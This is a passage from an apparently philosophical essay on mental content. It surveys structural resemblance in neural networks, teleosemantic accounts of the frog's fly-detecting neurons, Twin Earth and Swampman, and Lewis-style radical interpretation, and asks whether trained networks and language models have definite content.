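Changes of this sort can also affect Lässig's matrix, at least in ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues point out that multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. If we made one hidden unit's outgoing weights large enough in this way, they would dominate the comparison and push nearly all the cosines towards 1 or −1. The search would then probably fail. If the cosines determined content, the output units would also lose their content, even though the network would still recognize digits exactly as before.

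A structural theorist could reasonably reply that two systems may behave alike and still represent things differently. A person who reasons and a person who has memorized the answers, for example, may behave alike for a while. Some of these differences also affect how robust a network is. Braun and colleagues prove that, among networks that only add up weighted inputs, those that best withstand random changes to their weights all have the same pattern of similarities between hidden activations, which the training data determine. Withstanding input noise or doing well on new data does not require any single pattern. Dropout also disturbs a network internally during training, so a similar effect might help explain why Lässig's dropout networks resembled one another so closely, though neither paper tests this.

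The freedom to rearrange activations also creates a practical problem, because neuroscientists often compare brains and models by their patterns of similarity. Braun and colleagues found in simulations that how well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on the kind of solution each had reached than on whether they computed the same function. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues also warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

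### Structural resemblance

The elephant network's hidden activations match the outline of two elephants, but the network has nothing to do with elephants. This calls into question whether arrangement is enough for content, and theories of structural resemblance therefore need a criterion for which resemblances count.

According to Townsend (2023), these theories hold that relations between representations may systematically correspond to the organization of what they represent. Robert Cummins has defended a version of this idea, as have Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie in joint work. The usual example is a map, where the distances between the dots for three towns are proportional to the distances between the towns, even though the dots don't look like towns.

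The model in Moisl (2023), *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, includes a network trained to reproduce its input from a smaller hidden layer. After it learned the 26 letters as 12 × 12 grids of pixels, cluster analysis grouped the hidden activations in much the same way as the letters themselves. Moisl concludes that the activations are about the letters without needing an interpreter, because the letters caused them, their structure mirrors that of the letters, and they affect what the network does. The account doesn't extend to words such as "truth", because truth, as Moisl admits, has no shape for the senses to copy. The same seems to be true of "if" and "or".

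### Newman's objection

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had already identified the main difficulty in 1928, in a different debate. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the qualities of the things in it. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. A group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a set of dots with one dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. It doesn't matter what the relation is. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so we can take any objects we like and list the pairs that give the structure we want. So if we are told only that some relation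 gives the world a certain structure, we learn only how many things there are, or at least that there are enough of them.

For the digit networks, the objection is that the pattern among the ten output units matches any ten things. We can pair the units with ten digits, ten coins or ten rivers, in 3,628,800 ways for each set, and for every pairing some relation among the ten things has the same structure as the pattern among the units.

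Newman thought that excluding relations that are mere lists would not help, because trivial relations that are not lists are easy to find. If we name four events a, α, β and γ, then the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" really holds between a and each of the others, but not among the others. He also saw no way to call one relation more important than another if we know only which things each one connects. His own solution was to allow that we directly know one relation, which he called causal proximity.

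Later defenders of Russell's view have taken similar approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports that Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi restrict the relations to natural or causally significant ones. William Demopoulos objects that theories can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural.

The causal reply works for the network's own structure. The weights are physical connections with definite effects, and it is a substantial fact that ten units have one pattern of weights and not another. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes the trivial claim that some relation or other has a given structure from the non-trivial claim that particular relations have it.

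The reply is less helpful in settling which things in the world the units correspond to, and which relation between those things counts towards the match. Visual similarity between digits is a natural choice, but other sets of ten things could have the same pattern of natural relations. We could add that the units represent digits because images of digits cause them to respond, but that answer depends on the network's surroundings. Cummins allows for error by distinguishing what a representation resembles from its target, the thing it is supposed to represent on a given occasion, but something other than resemblance has to select the target. Structure can therefore explain much about how a network represents digits, but it does not explain by itself why the network represents digits rather than something else.

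### Content without a match to the world

Integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, avoids this difficulty by identifying an experience with the structure of causes and effects within the system that has it, so no match with anything outside the system is needed. To find this structure, one works out how much the current state of each group of units narrows down the system's previous and next states. The structure counts only to the extent that cutting the system into separate parts would destroy it.

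A high output from the two-input threshold unit, for instance, is compatible with only one combination of inputs a moment earlier, while a low output is compatible with three. This is true whether we read the unit as AND or as OR, so we don't have to choose between them. Lässig cites the theory to support the claim that conscious states must specify their own contents, and mentions work by Andrew Haun and Tononi on how a system's structure could account for the way space feels.

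Under the theory, however, Lässig's classifiers would have no such content, because signals in them travel only forwards. A network without feedback has no integrated information in the theory's sense, even if it can identify every digit and its output units are easy to tell apart.

If the theory is right about experience, it supplies content that is intrinsic and definite, but it is much less clear how that content could be a proposition. A structure of causes and effects might be what it is like to see an extended space, but the belief that Paris is the capital of France is about a city, and it can be false. Explaining either fact would require a link between the structure and Paris, and the theory was meant to explain content without such links.

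## The frog's fly-detecting neurons

Structure alone could not explain why the digit networks represented digits rather than some other ten things. Many philosophers therefore look outside the network, at what causes its states and what those states have been useful for. They often test such theories on the frog, whose eyes contain neurons that respond to small, dark, moving objects. A fly is such an object, but it is also food, so the neurons might represent flies, food, small, dark, moving objects in general, or something else.

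### What the neurons respond to

Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve for *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). They kept a frog still, with one eye facing the inside of a grey metal hemisphere, and used magnets to move objects across the inner surface. They looked for whatever made each fibre fire most, then varied everything else to find out which feature mattered.

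"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (Lettvin et al., 1959) describes four main kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve. Three respond respectively to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming. The fourth, the convexity detectors, respond to a small dark object entering a certain part of the frog's view, but not to a long straight edge. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, a convexity detector did not respond. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

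"Small dark moving thing" is only a rough description, because a fibre can keep firing after the object has stopped. Lettvin and colleagues name each kind of fibre after the quality that excites it most. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but a small black disc has the relevant quality as much as a bug does. The frog is no more discriminating than the fibres, since it will starve among food that doesn't move and leap at any object of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm.

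The three candidate contents differ in what counts as a mistake:

| What makes the neurons fire | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | correct | correct |
| an edible beetle | mistake | correct | correct |
| a lead pellet | mistake | mistake | correct |

The frog is a useful test case because it has no language, and nobody designed its neurons or uses them as signs. But philosophers generally simplify the science by assuming that these fibres make a frog snap at its prey. The frogs in the experiment were not hunting, so the recordings don't show this.

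### Information and the disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith 2000) says that much of neuroscience assumes this theory, and objects that a state has too many causes. A dog causes someone's "dog" state, but so do the light that reaches the eye and the dog's ancestors. The theory also makes misrepresentation impossible. If both flies and pellets make the frog's neurons fire, the neurons represent "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

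Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) relies on information instead of causes. A state R carries the information that C if, under suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

If a doorbell rings only when someone is at the door, its ringing carries the information that someone is there. If squirrels start to ring the bell too, its ringing no longer carries that information. In a pond where flies are the only small dark moving things, the firing of the frog's neurons carries the information that there is a fly, that there is food and that there is a small dark moving thing. If a researcher adds inedible pellets that are also small, dark and moving, the firing carries only the information that there is a small dark moving thing. On this theory, the content is therefore more plausibly "small dark moving thing" than "fly" or "food".

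Dretske needed to allow for mistakes, but a state that carries the information that something is so can't be wrong about it. His 1981 solution, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), was that a state represents what it carries information about when the subject finishes learning to use it. This solution doesn't apply to the frog's detectors if they are innate, as Lettvin and colleagues thought.

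From 1986, Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which allows for error because something can fail to perform its function. The remaining difficulty is to determine what that function is. Dretske's example was ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud, where they can survive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygenated water, where they die. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Similarly, the function of the frog's neurons might be to indicate food, small dark moving things or even a pattern of light on the retina.

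Dretske suggested that content is definite only in creatures that can always learn new ways to detect the same thing. His reason was that no fixed list of nearer causes could be what such a creature represents. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so such a list exists for every creature. Dretske later dropped the requirement, except for contents that explain behaviour. This change leaves the function of the frog's neurons as unclear as before.

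### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates his theory of asymmetric dependence to 1987 and a refined version to 1990. In outline, a state R means C if:

- it is a law that Cs cause R
- anything else that causes R does so only because Cs do
- Cs would still cause R even if the other things did not.

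On a dark night, for example, a horse might make someone think "cow". Horses can cause that thought only because cows do, but cows would still cause it if horses never did.

Flies make the frog's neurons fire only because flies are small, dark and moving. If small dark moving things no longer had this effect, flies wouldn't have it either. But if flies became large and pale, other small dark moving things would still make the neurons fire. According to the theory, the firing therefore means "small dark moving thing".

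By the same reasoning, Fodor's condition seems to imply that the neurons represent a pattern on the retina rather than small dark moving things. Such things affect the neurons only by casting that pattern, which would have the same effect if something else produced it. A similar result for people would be hard to accept, because someone who wants to sit down walks towards a chair, not a pattern of light. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both this problem and the disjunction problem "the hard problem" for theories that rely only on causes and probabilities.

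Fodor's laws also apply only to an "intact" perceiver. If "intact" means that the perceiver's senses work properly, then his theory needs biological functions after all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on teleological theories.

### Biological function

Teleological theories usually explain functions by natural selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce. A heart that can't pump still has that function, so a theory that bases content on function can allow for error.

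In Ruth Millikan's version, what a representation means depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, gives the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means that there is a leopard and the second that there is an eagle, because those are the circumstances in which each response helps the monkeys survive.

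The frog's prey-catching system is the consumer of the neurons' signal. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on Millikan's theory the neurons represent food. The content "fly" would be too narrow, because any other edible insect would have fed the frog just as well.

The frogs also needed oxygen and gravity, but Millikan can exclude these because she counts only conditions that vary with the signal. Other conditions are harder to exclude, since snapping would not have helped if the fly had carried a disease or a crow had been standing nearby. Critics object that the signal's content then becomes something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

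Karen Neander looks instead at the producer, the system that generates the representation. The frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, and natural selection can't have favoured an ability that no frog had. It favoured responding to things that look a certain way, so on Neander's theory the content is "small dark moving thing". She excludes the pattern on the retina as the content because the system responds to the object by responding to the pattern, not the other way round. Her theory still allows for mistakes, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

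Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, about which the two theories disagree more sharply. A mutation makes some kimu detect red and enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Neander's theory, the new brain state represents red. On Millikan's, it represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

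Millikan accepts this result. Neander and Peter Schulte argue that her theory fits poorly with the science of vision, in which the visual system represents an object's visible features first and its hidden ones later, if at all. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) recommends this sort of empirical test over intuitions about what frogs see. Neander and Schulte's argument is persuasive for the retina, but "food" seems to better explain why the snapping has lasted for so many generations.

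Some philosophers don't think we have to choose between the candidate contents. Nicholas Agar proposed combining them into "small dark moving food". Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that one state can have several contents at once, but that a theory can still exclude most candidates. Multiple contents may be acceptable for frogs, but someone who thinks that 68 + 57 is 125 doesn't seem to be thinking several things at once.

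Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) explains content through a system's task functions and the relations it can exploit, such as correlation and structural correspondence. A task function is an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied conditions, and that has become stable through evolution, learning or its contribution to the organism's survival. Roughly, a state's content is the condition whose relation to the state most directly explains how the system achieves that outcome. For the frog, the outcome is catching food. The neurons' correlation with small dark moving things helps only because such things are usually food, so Shea's theory seems to favour "food", or more exactly "food in that direction".

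### Properties that always go together

Fodor objected in 1990 that natural selection can't distinguish between properties that always occurred together. If every small dark moving thing in the frog's habitat was a fly, snapping at small dark moving things was exactly as useful as snapping at flies.

The usual reply is that only some properties explain why a trait spread. A heart makes a thumping noise whenever it pumps, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. This reply rules out properties that made no difference, but it leaves both "food" and "small dark moving thing" as candidates, because the fly's look triggered the snap and its nutrients kept the frog alive. Millikan and Neander therefore need their further principles. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* concludes that thirty years of work had not solved the problem satisfactorily, and offers another version of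 the theory, based on explanation.

In 1996 Fodor discussed properties that necessarily go together, such as being triangular (having three angles) and being trilateral (having three sides). No ancestor could have met a closed, straight-sided figure with one property but not the other, so selection could not have favoured a response to one over the other. Equivalent formulas raise the same problem.

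The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. The first accepts coarse-grained content. If being triangular and being trilateral have exactly the same effects, they may be one property, and the two concepts would differ only in their vehicles or their roles in reasoning. The second reply is that the concepts have different parts, since one contains the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side. Angles and sides are different things, so causes or selection could give each of these simpler concepts its own content.

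A theory of function may need such parts anyway. David Papineau applied functions to whole beliefs and desires. On his account, the function of the desire for food is to get us food. If someone goes to the fridge because of this desire and a belief, the belief's content is whatever must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire, namely that there is food in the fridge. But a person can want something nobody has ever wanted, such as to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. That desire has no history of success, so its content must come from its parts.

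The appeal to parts is harder to make for "if A then B" and "not A, or B", because logical words, unlike "angle" and "side", don't stand for anything in the world that could cause a response. A theorist could say that the function of the symbol for "or" is to support certain inferences, but this would add inferential role to the theory. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) similarly uses function to explain how a state can apply a predicate to a subject. These additions might work, but then the additions, rather than the frog's kind of relation to the world, would distinguish equivalent thoughts. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan writes that no theory based on information or function picks out content as fine-grained and definite as we usually take mental content to be.

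### Twin Earth and Swampman

All these theories reject premise 3, because they explain the neurons' content by what fed the frog's ancestors or what would make the neurons fire, and neither is intrinsic to the neurons. Both are still facts whether or not anyone interprets them, as is the wound that caused a scar.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment (1975) supports this rejection. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Suppose that in 1700, before anyone knew what water was made of, a woman on Earth had an exact double there, ignoring the water in their bodies. According to Putnam, when each thought "water is wet", the woman on Earth was thinking about H₂O and her double about XYZ. If so, nothing inside them fixed what they were thinking about. Causal and teleological theories can explain the difference,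 because the two women had grown up with different liquids.

A twin frog would be less affected. If the insects on its planet belonged to other species but looked the same and were just as nutritious, its neurons could not represent "fly", but they could still represent "food" or "small dark moving thing". How much the content varies with the frog's surroundings therefore depends on which of these three the neurons represent.

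Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987) is a more serious challenge. By accident, particles come together in a swamp to form an exact physical copy of Davidson that talks just as he would. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so if content depends on history, he has no beliefs. Fodor's theory avoids this result because it depends on what would cause Swampman's states rather than on their history. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but Swampman could soon acquire some, because on Shea's theory learning and survival also create functions.

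Dretske defended the historical view with a story about a car. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old Toyota, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Nothing ever gave this gauge the function of measuring fuel, so it can't be broken, though we may want to say it is. Dretske thinks we make the same mistake when we credit Swampman with beliefs. Millikan and Neander add that intuitions can't settle the matter, since XYZ would also strike us as water without being water.

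These replies are consistent, but they face a problem. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, a ripe tomato looks red to him, and that already seems to be a state with content. Dretske avoided this problem by denying that Swampman has sensations.

Another objection is that science should classify things by what they can do, and Swampman's states can do whatever Davidson's can. But biology doesn't always classify this way, since the failed kidneys of someone on dialysis are still kidneys. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, asks whether teleological theories mistakenly use evolution to explain what a system is like now, and argues that a theory must also identify the present properties that give the system content. This demand preserves some of the appeal of premise 3.

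### Narrow content

Davidson and Swampman are exactly alike from the skin inwards, and the women on Earth and Twin Earth are almost exactly alike. Narrow content is content that depends only on what such doubles share. Fodor once defended a version in which narrow content is a rule that assigns an ordinary content to a state in each environment. The women's shared rule gives thoughts about H₂O on Earth and about XYZ on Twin Earth.

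This keeps something intrinsic, but it isn't enough for the argument. The rule is neither true nor false, because it needs an environment to yield something that can be true. It also can't distinguish between equivalent formulas if ordinary content is coarse-grained. Another version identifies narrow content with inferential role, which could distinguish the formulas, but inferences alone don't determine how to interpret the states.

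### Training as a source of function

Artificial networks have no evolutionary history, but most have been trained. Skokowski (1996), in *Mental Content and the Causal History of Neural Substrates*, discusses a network that learned to distinguish the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. He argues that its learning history caused its weights, and that weights that do this job are extremely unlikely to arise in any other way. The weights therefore carry information about the kinds of event that produced them.

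Goldstein and Levinstein apply the idea to language models. They regard training, which changes a model's weights to reduce its errors, as a form of artificial selection. The function of an arrangement of weights then depends on how it helped reduce those errors. The resulting content can belong to the model even though people choose what counts as an error, just as a sheepdog's herding instinct is its own even though farmers chose which dogs to breed.

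It is less clear what the function concerns. Learning to predict the next word seems to give a model a function that concerns text, not the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in later training, which can push a model to match its answers to the facts. They also suggest that a model could learn the standards of a limited subject, such as the rules of a game, from enough records of play. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that training with human ratings rewards answers people like and applies no direct pressure to represent the truth. A state produced by this training might therefore have the function of tracking what is true or what raters believe, much as the frog's neurons might track food or small dark moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein still conclude that language models have internal representations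 of the world, but they rely on several theories of content, not only on selection.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that theories based only on evolutionary history will struggle to explain what language models can do, and recommends looking at both what causes a state and what the rest of the system does with it. This approach allows more kinds of system to have content, but training has the same limit as natural selection. Training can't favor one of several equivalent formulas for XOR, because the network makes the same errors whichever one we use to describe the task.

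## A person interpreted from the physical facts alone

The first premise of the argument is that people have definite thoughts, so someone can think p without thinking an equivalent q. None of the networks so far clearly met that standard, but perhaps people don't either. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) describes a case that tests this, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out from these facts alone what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

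### What makes an interpretation of Karl correct

The facts include the masses and charges of Karl's particles, his whole physical history, and how he would have moved in other circumstances. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, not how anyone could discover them. He assumes that two Karls who shared all these facts could not think different things. This assumption is weaker than premise 3, because the facts cover Karl's history and his exchanges with his surroundings as well as his brain.

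An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to Karl and meanings to his sentences. For Lewis, a correct one satisfies six principles, which he takes from common sense:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place, given his evidence and upbringing.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other.
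- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
- Manifestation: he is normally disposed to say what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

There may be no interpretation that satisfies all six principles perfectly, so Lewis accepts that several compromises could be equally good. He also accepts that the meanings of whole sentences may not settle the meanings of single words. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could both satisfy the principles perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had overlooked a principle. He calls this his credo, and it is not independent evidence that Karl's beliefs are definite.

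Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that we shouldn't interpret Karl in isolation. A certain hardware state of a pocket calculator counts as having 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of the same model, even if it does something else in a defective one. Similarly, whether one of Karl's brain states is the belief that he is a fool depends partly on what such states do in other people. The state is intrinsic to Karl, but what makes it that belief "is not entirely intrinsic". Lewis therefore rejects premise 3, but only to a limited extent, because he thinks exceptions like the defective calculator must be rare.

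Nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Researchers come much closer to having them for AI systems, so Chalmers proposes a computational version of Lewis's problem that starts from a system's algorithm, its states and any relevant surroundings. But more data would not make the answer more definite, because Lewis's problem already assumes all the physical facts.

### Quine, Davidson and Dennett

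W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that the facts fit more than one translation of a language. Suppose a linguist hears the speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the speakers' expression for "is the same as". A rival linguist could translate that expression as "belongs to the same rabbit as".

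Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, separates two claims that readers often confuse. One is that nothing settles what single terms refer to, and the other is that nothing settles what whole sentences mean. The rabbit example supports only the first, because "there is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached part of a rabbit" are rival interpretations that differ in what their terms refer to but are true in the same situations.

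Looking inside the speaker's head may not help us decide between the ordinary theory of reference and a perverse one. Calvo Garzón argues that if the brain works like a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back into later processing, psychological simplicity favours neither. If the brain instead contained a language of thought, the ordinary translation might match its symbols more simply.

Donald Davidson gave charity a central role in interpretation. If Karl shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears, we could take him to mean that there is a lion, or that there is a tree and suppose that he always mistakes lions for trees. Davidson's interpreter chooses the first reading because it makes Karl right about most things. Davidson accepted that several interpretations would survive, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.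 On that view, if two equally good interpretations assign Karl the beliefs p and q, there is no further fact about which one he really holds.

Daniel Dennett went further and denied that there is any original content. He imagines a vending machine, built to accept American quarters, that is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and metal. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means "local coin", and accepting the local coin, once a mistake, is now correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks people differ from the machine only in having natural selection as their designer. If he is right, human content is as derived as the machine's, and premise 3 loses the contrast it depends on.

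If natural selection gives Karl's thoughts their content, however, that content is as uncertain as the content of the frog's neurons. Dennett accepts this result. He also wrote in 1991 that two quite different sets of beliefs could fit a person equally well, with no deeper fact about which set is correct.

The regress of interpreters would be a serious problem for such views if someone had to interpret Karl before he could think. Lewis avoids it because his all-knowing interpreter only dramatizes the principles, which apply to Karl whether or not anyone uses them.

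### Changing what every word refers to

Hilary Putnam turned Quine's puzzle into a recipe. Take a world that contains only a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex and a cherry, in which Rex chases Felix and nothing else chases anything. Let f be a rule that replaces Felix with Rex, Rex with the cherry, and the cherry with Felix. Now apply f to everything the words refer to:

| Expression | Ordinary reference | Reference after f |
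|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the cherry |
| "is a cat" | Felix | Rex |
| "is a dog" | Rex | the cherry |
| "chases" | Rex, then Felix | the cherry, then Rex |

"Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to Rex and "is a cat" now applies to Rex. "Rex chases Felix" is also still true, because the new relation holds between the cherry and Rex. "Felix is a dog" was false and remains false. This works for every sentence because f never replaces two things with the same thing, so that for any thing x and any group G,

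f(x) is in f(G) if and only if x is in G

Sentences with "all" and "some" keep their truth values too, because f covers everything in the world.

The result also covers what would have been true in other circumstances. After the change, "is a cat" means something like "is what f puts in place of a cat". If Felix had been a dog, "Felix is a cat" would have been false on both readings. Putnam (1981) extended the method to possible situations that contain different things. In his example, "A cat is on a mat" has the same truth value on both readings in every possible situation, although on the new reading "cat" sometimes refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.

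The two readings therefore give each sentence equivalent contents. Someone who takes propositions to be sets of situations can accept this, since both readings assign the same set. But the recipe is a problem for structured propositions, because it replaces their parts.

According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam rejected as absurd the result that "cat" might refer to cherries, and took it to refute metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of our theories. He answered the objection that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say it by pointing out that this claim is one more sentence, so the recipe can also change what "causes" refers to.

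Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that this confuses two requirements. One is that a sentence about causes should be true, which is easy to arrange by reinterpreting it. The other is that words should actually stand in the right causal relation to things. Lewis seems right, because if reference depends on causes, it does so whatever the word "causes" refers to.

### Perverse beliefs that fit Karl's behaviour

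Lewis thinks we should start with thoughts and explain language afterwards, but he finds that the same threat arises for thoughts. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he considers an interpretation that assigns a probability and a value to each possible world. The interpretation fits Karl if he always does what has the highest expected value according to these assignments, given his evidence.

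Suppose that two worlds are the same in everything Karl will ever observe or do. In the first, the places he never sees are ordinary, and in the second they are horrible. A reasonable interpretation might give them these invented numbers:

| | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Horrible world | 0.001 | −100 | −0.1 |

If we swap the two rows of numbers, the total probability is still 0.301 and the last column still adds up to 2.9. Karl's behaviour depends only on these totals, so the new interpretation fits him equally well. But under this interpretation, he considers the horrible world much more likely and would be glad to live in it.

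Unlike Putnam's readings, these two are not equivalent, because they differ on which worlds Karl thinks likely. Taking propositions to be sets of situations therefore doesn't rule out the perverse interpretation, so some further fact has to.

### Natural properties

Lewis says that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one that assigns the more natural properties as content. Natural properties mark real similarities between things. The most natural are those that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. The shorter the chain of definitions linking another property to these, the more natural it is. Being green is less natural than having a certain charge but far more natural than being "grue", a property Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then.

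*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that "use plus naturalness" is a rule of thumb rather than Lewis's theory. For thought, naturalness enters through charity, which favors interpretations that make the person reasonable. A reasonable person expects new emeralds to be green rather than grue, and wants a long life rather than one whose ideal length depends on the weekday of their birth.

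Lewis applies this to Kripke's quus, which is less natural than addition, or "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an extra case for large numbers. If nothing in Karl favours either function, he means addition by default. To mean quus, he would have to do something that showed it, such as deciding to tease philosophers by using quus from now on.

Kripke dismissed the appeal to simplicity, but Lewis can reply that naturalness is part of what it is to mean something, rather than evidence of what is meant. This reply to the sceptic is coherent, and it explains how a finite brain could have a thought that covers infinitely many cases. But we could not learn from anything we observed about Karl whether the world really contains a ranking of properties that helps determine meaning in this way.

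Lewis can accept that all of Karl's intrinsic properties fit both addition and quus, as premise 4 would require, because he locates the difference in the functions themselves. No interpreter creates that difference, so premise 3 is false if he is right.

Naturalness is much less useful for choosing between equivalent formulas. In Lewis's model, beliefs are probabilities over possible worlds, so "if A then B" and "not A, or B" receive the same probability and count as one belief. If we use structured propositions instead, we need to know whether "if" is more natural than "not" and "or". We can define "if" using "not" and "or", but we can also define "or" using "if" and "not". The natural properties from physics include mass and charge but no logical words, so they give us no reason to prefer either starting set. "A or B" and "B or A" contain the same parts, so naturalness doesn't favour either.

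Lewis expects some indeterminacy to remain. His theory can exclude cherries as the meaning of "cat", but it may not settle Quine's original example, whether a word refers to rabbits or to their parts or stages. Lewis says that the parts and stages seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all.

### The interpretation that makes Karl most rational

Robert Williams developed the most detailed recent version of interpretationism in a 2020 book. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021) summarizes its three layers. Perceptions and intentions get their content from biological functions, as in theories about the frog. Beliefs and desires have whatever content makes the person most rational, given those perceptions and intentions. Language gets its content from thought, through convention.

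Rationality here includes trying to explain what one observes, as well as being consistent. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, uses this requirement to reject a twisted interpretation of a woman called Sally, which changes what all her concepts refer to but keeps the truth conditions of her thoughts. He argues that the twisted properties could not appear in good explanations. Karl means cats by "cat" because generalizations about cats explain things and generalizations about whatever f puts in their place do not.

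Williams needs this requirement because functions don't rule out twisted readings. Suppose part of a perceptual state has the function of responding when one thing is to the left of another. We can use f to define a twisted relation that holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when x is to the left of y. Whenever some pair of things has the first relation, some pair has the second, so the function fits the twisted relation too. To separate the two relations, causes or functions would have to distinguish between events that necessarily occur together, which Williams prefers not to assume.

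Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks this relies too little on perception and too much on rationality. If perception can represent two things as one metre apart, we can use the same relation in thinking about distances that nobody can see. Chalmers also points out that we can easily imagine people with no morals, and almost as easily people who never learn from experience, but it is much harder to imagine someone who rejects even the simplest deductions. This suggests that logic is more closely connected to content than the other requirements of reason are, though what we can imagine is modest evidence.

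Rationality could separate some equivalent thoughts if Karl's inner states have word-like parts. Williams allows for this by interpreting such parts where a thinker has them, and maps as maps. Suppose Karl infers B at once from A and a state that contains a certain symbol. His reasoning looks most rational if that symbol means "if". Another state, with parts for "not" and "or", might take him longer to use. Chalmers observes that this is very close to explaining content by inferential role. The interpretation depends mostly on the structure of Karl's states, so the theory gives different answers for two people whose brains store the same information in different forms.

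Williams had also assumed that each belief corresponds to a separate inner state. In reply to Adam Pautz, he now concedes that Sally could have a twin who shares her beliefs but whose brain works like a network without such states. The twin's thoughts would have coarse-grained content at best, unless something other than her inner states gave them structure.

### Content as a gloss

Even if words have a definite reference, reference may be special only because of our interests. Gamester and Williams discuss this view in *Radical parochialism about reference*. On this view, other relations between words and things would give the same truth conditions. They think the view would follow if we wanted reference only to generate truth conditions.

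Egan holds a similar view about all mental content, which she develops in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She argues that cognitive science explains an ability by the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. When we say what the mechanism's states represent, we are, on her view, adding a gloss that links the mathematics to what we wanted to explain. In David Marr's theory of early vision, for instance, cells compute a certain function of the light that reaches the eye. We say they represent edges because edges usually cause the relevant changes in light where we live. In other surroundings, we might say the same cells represent shadows.

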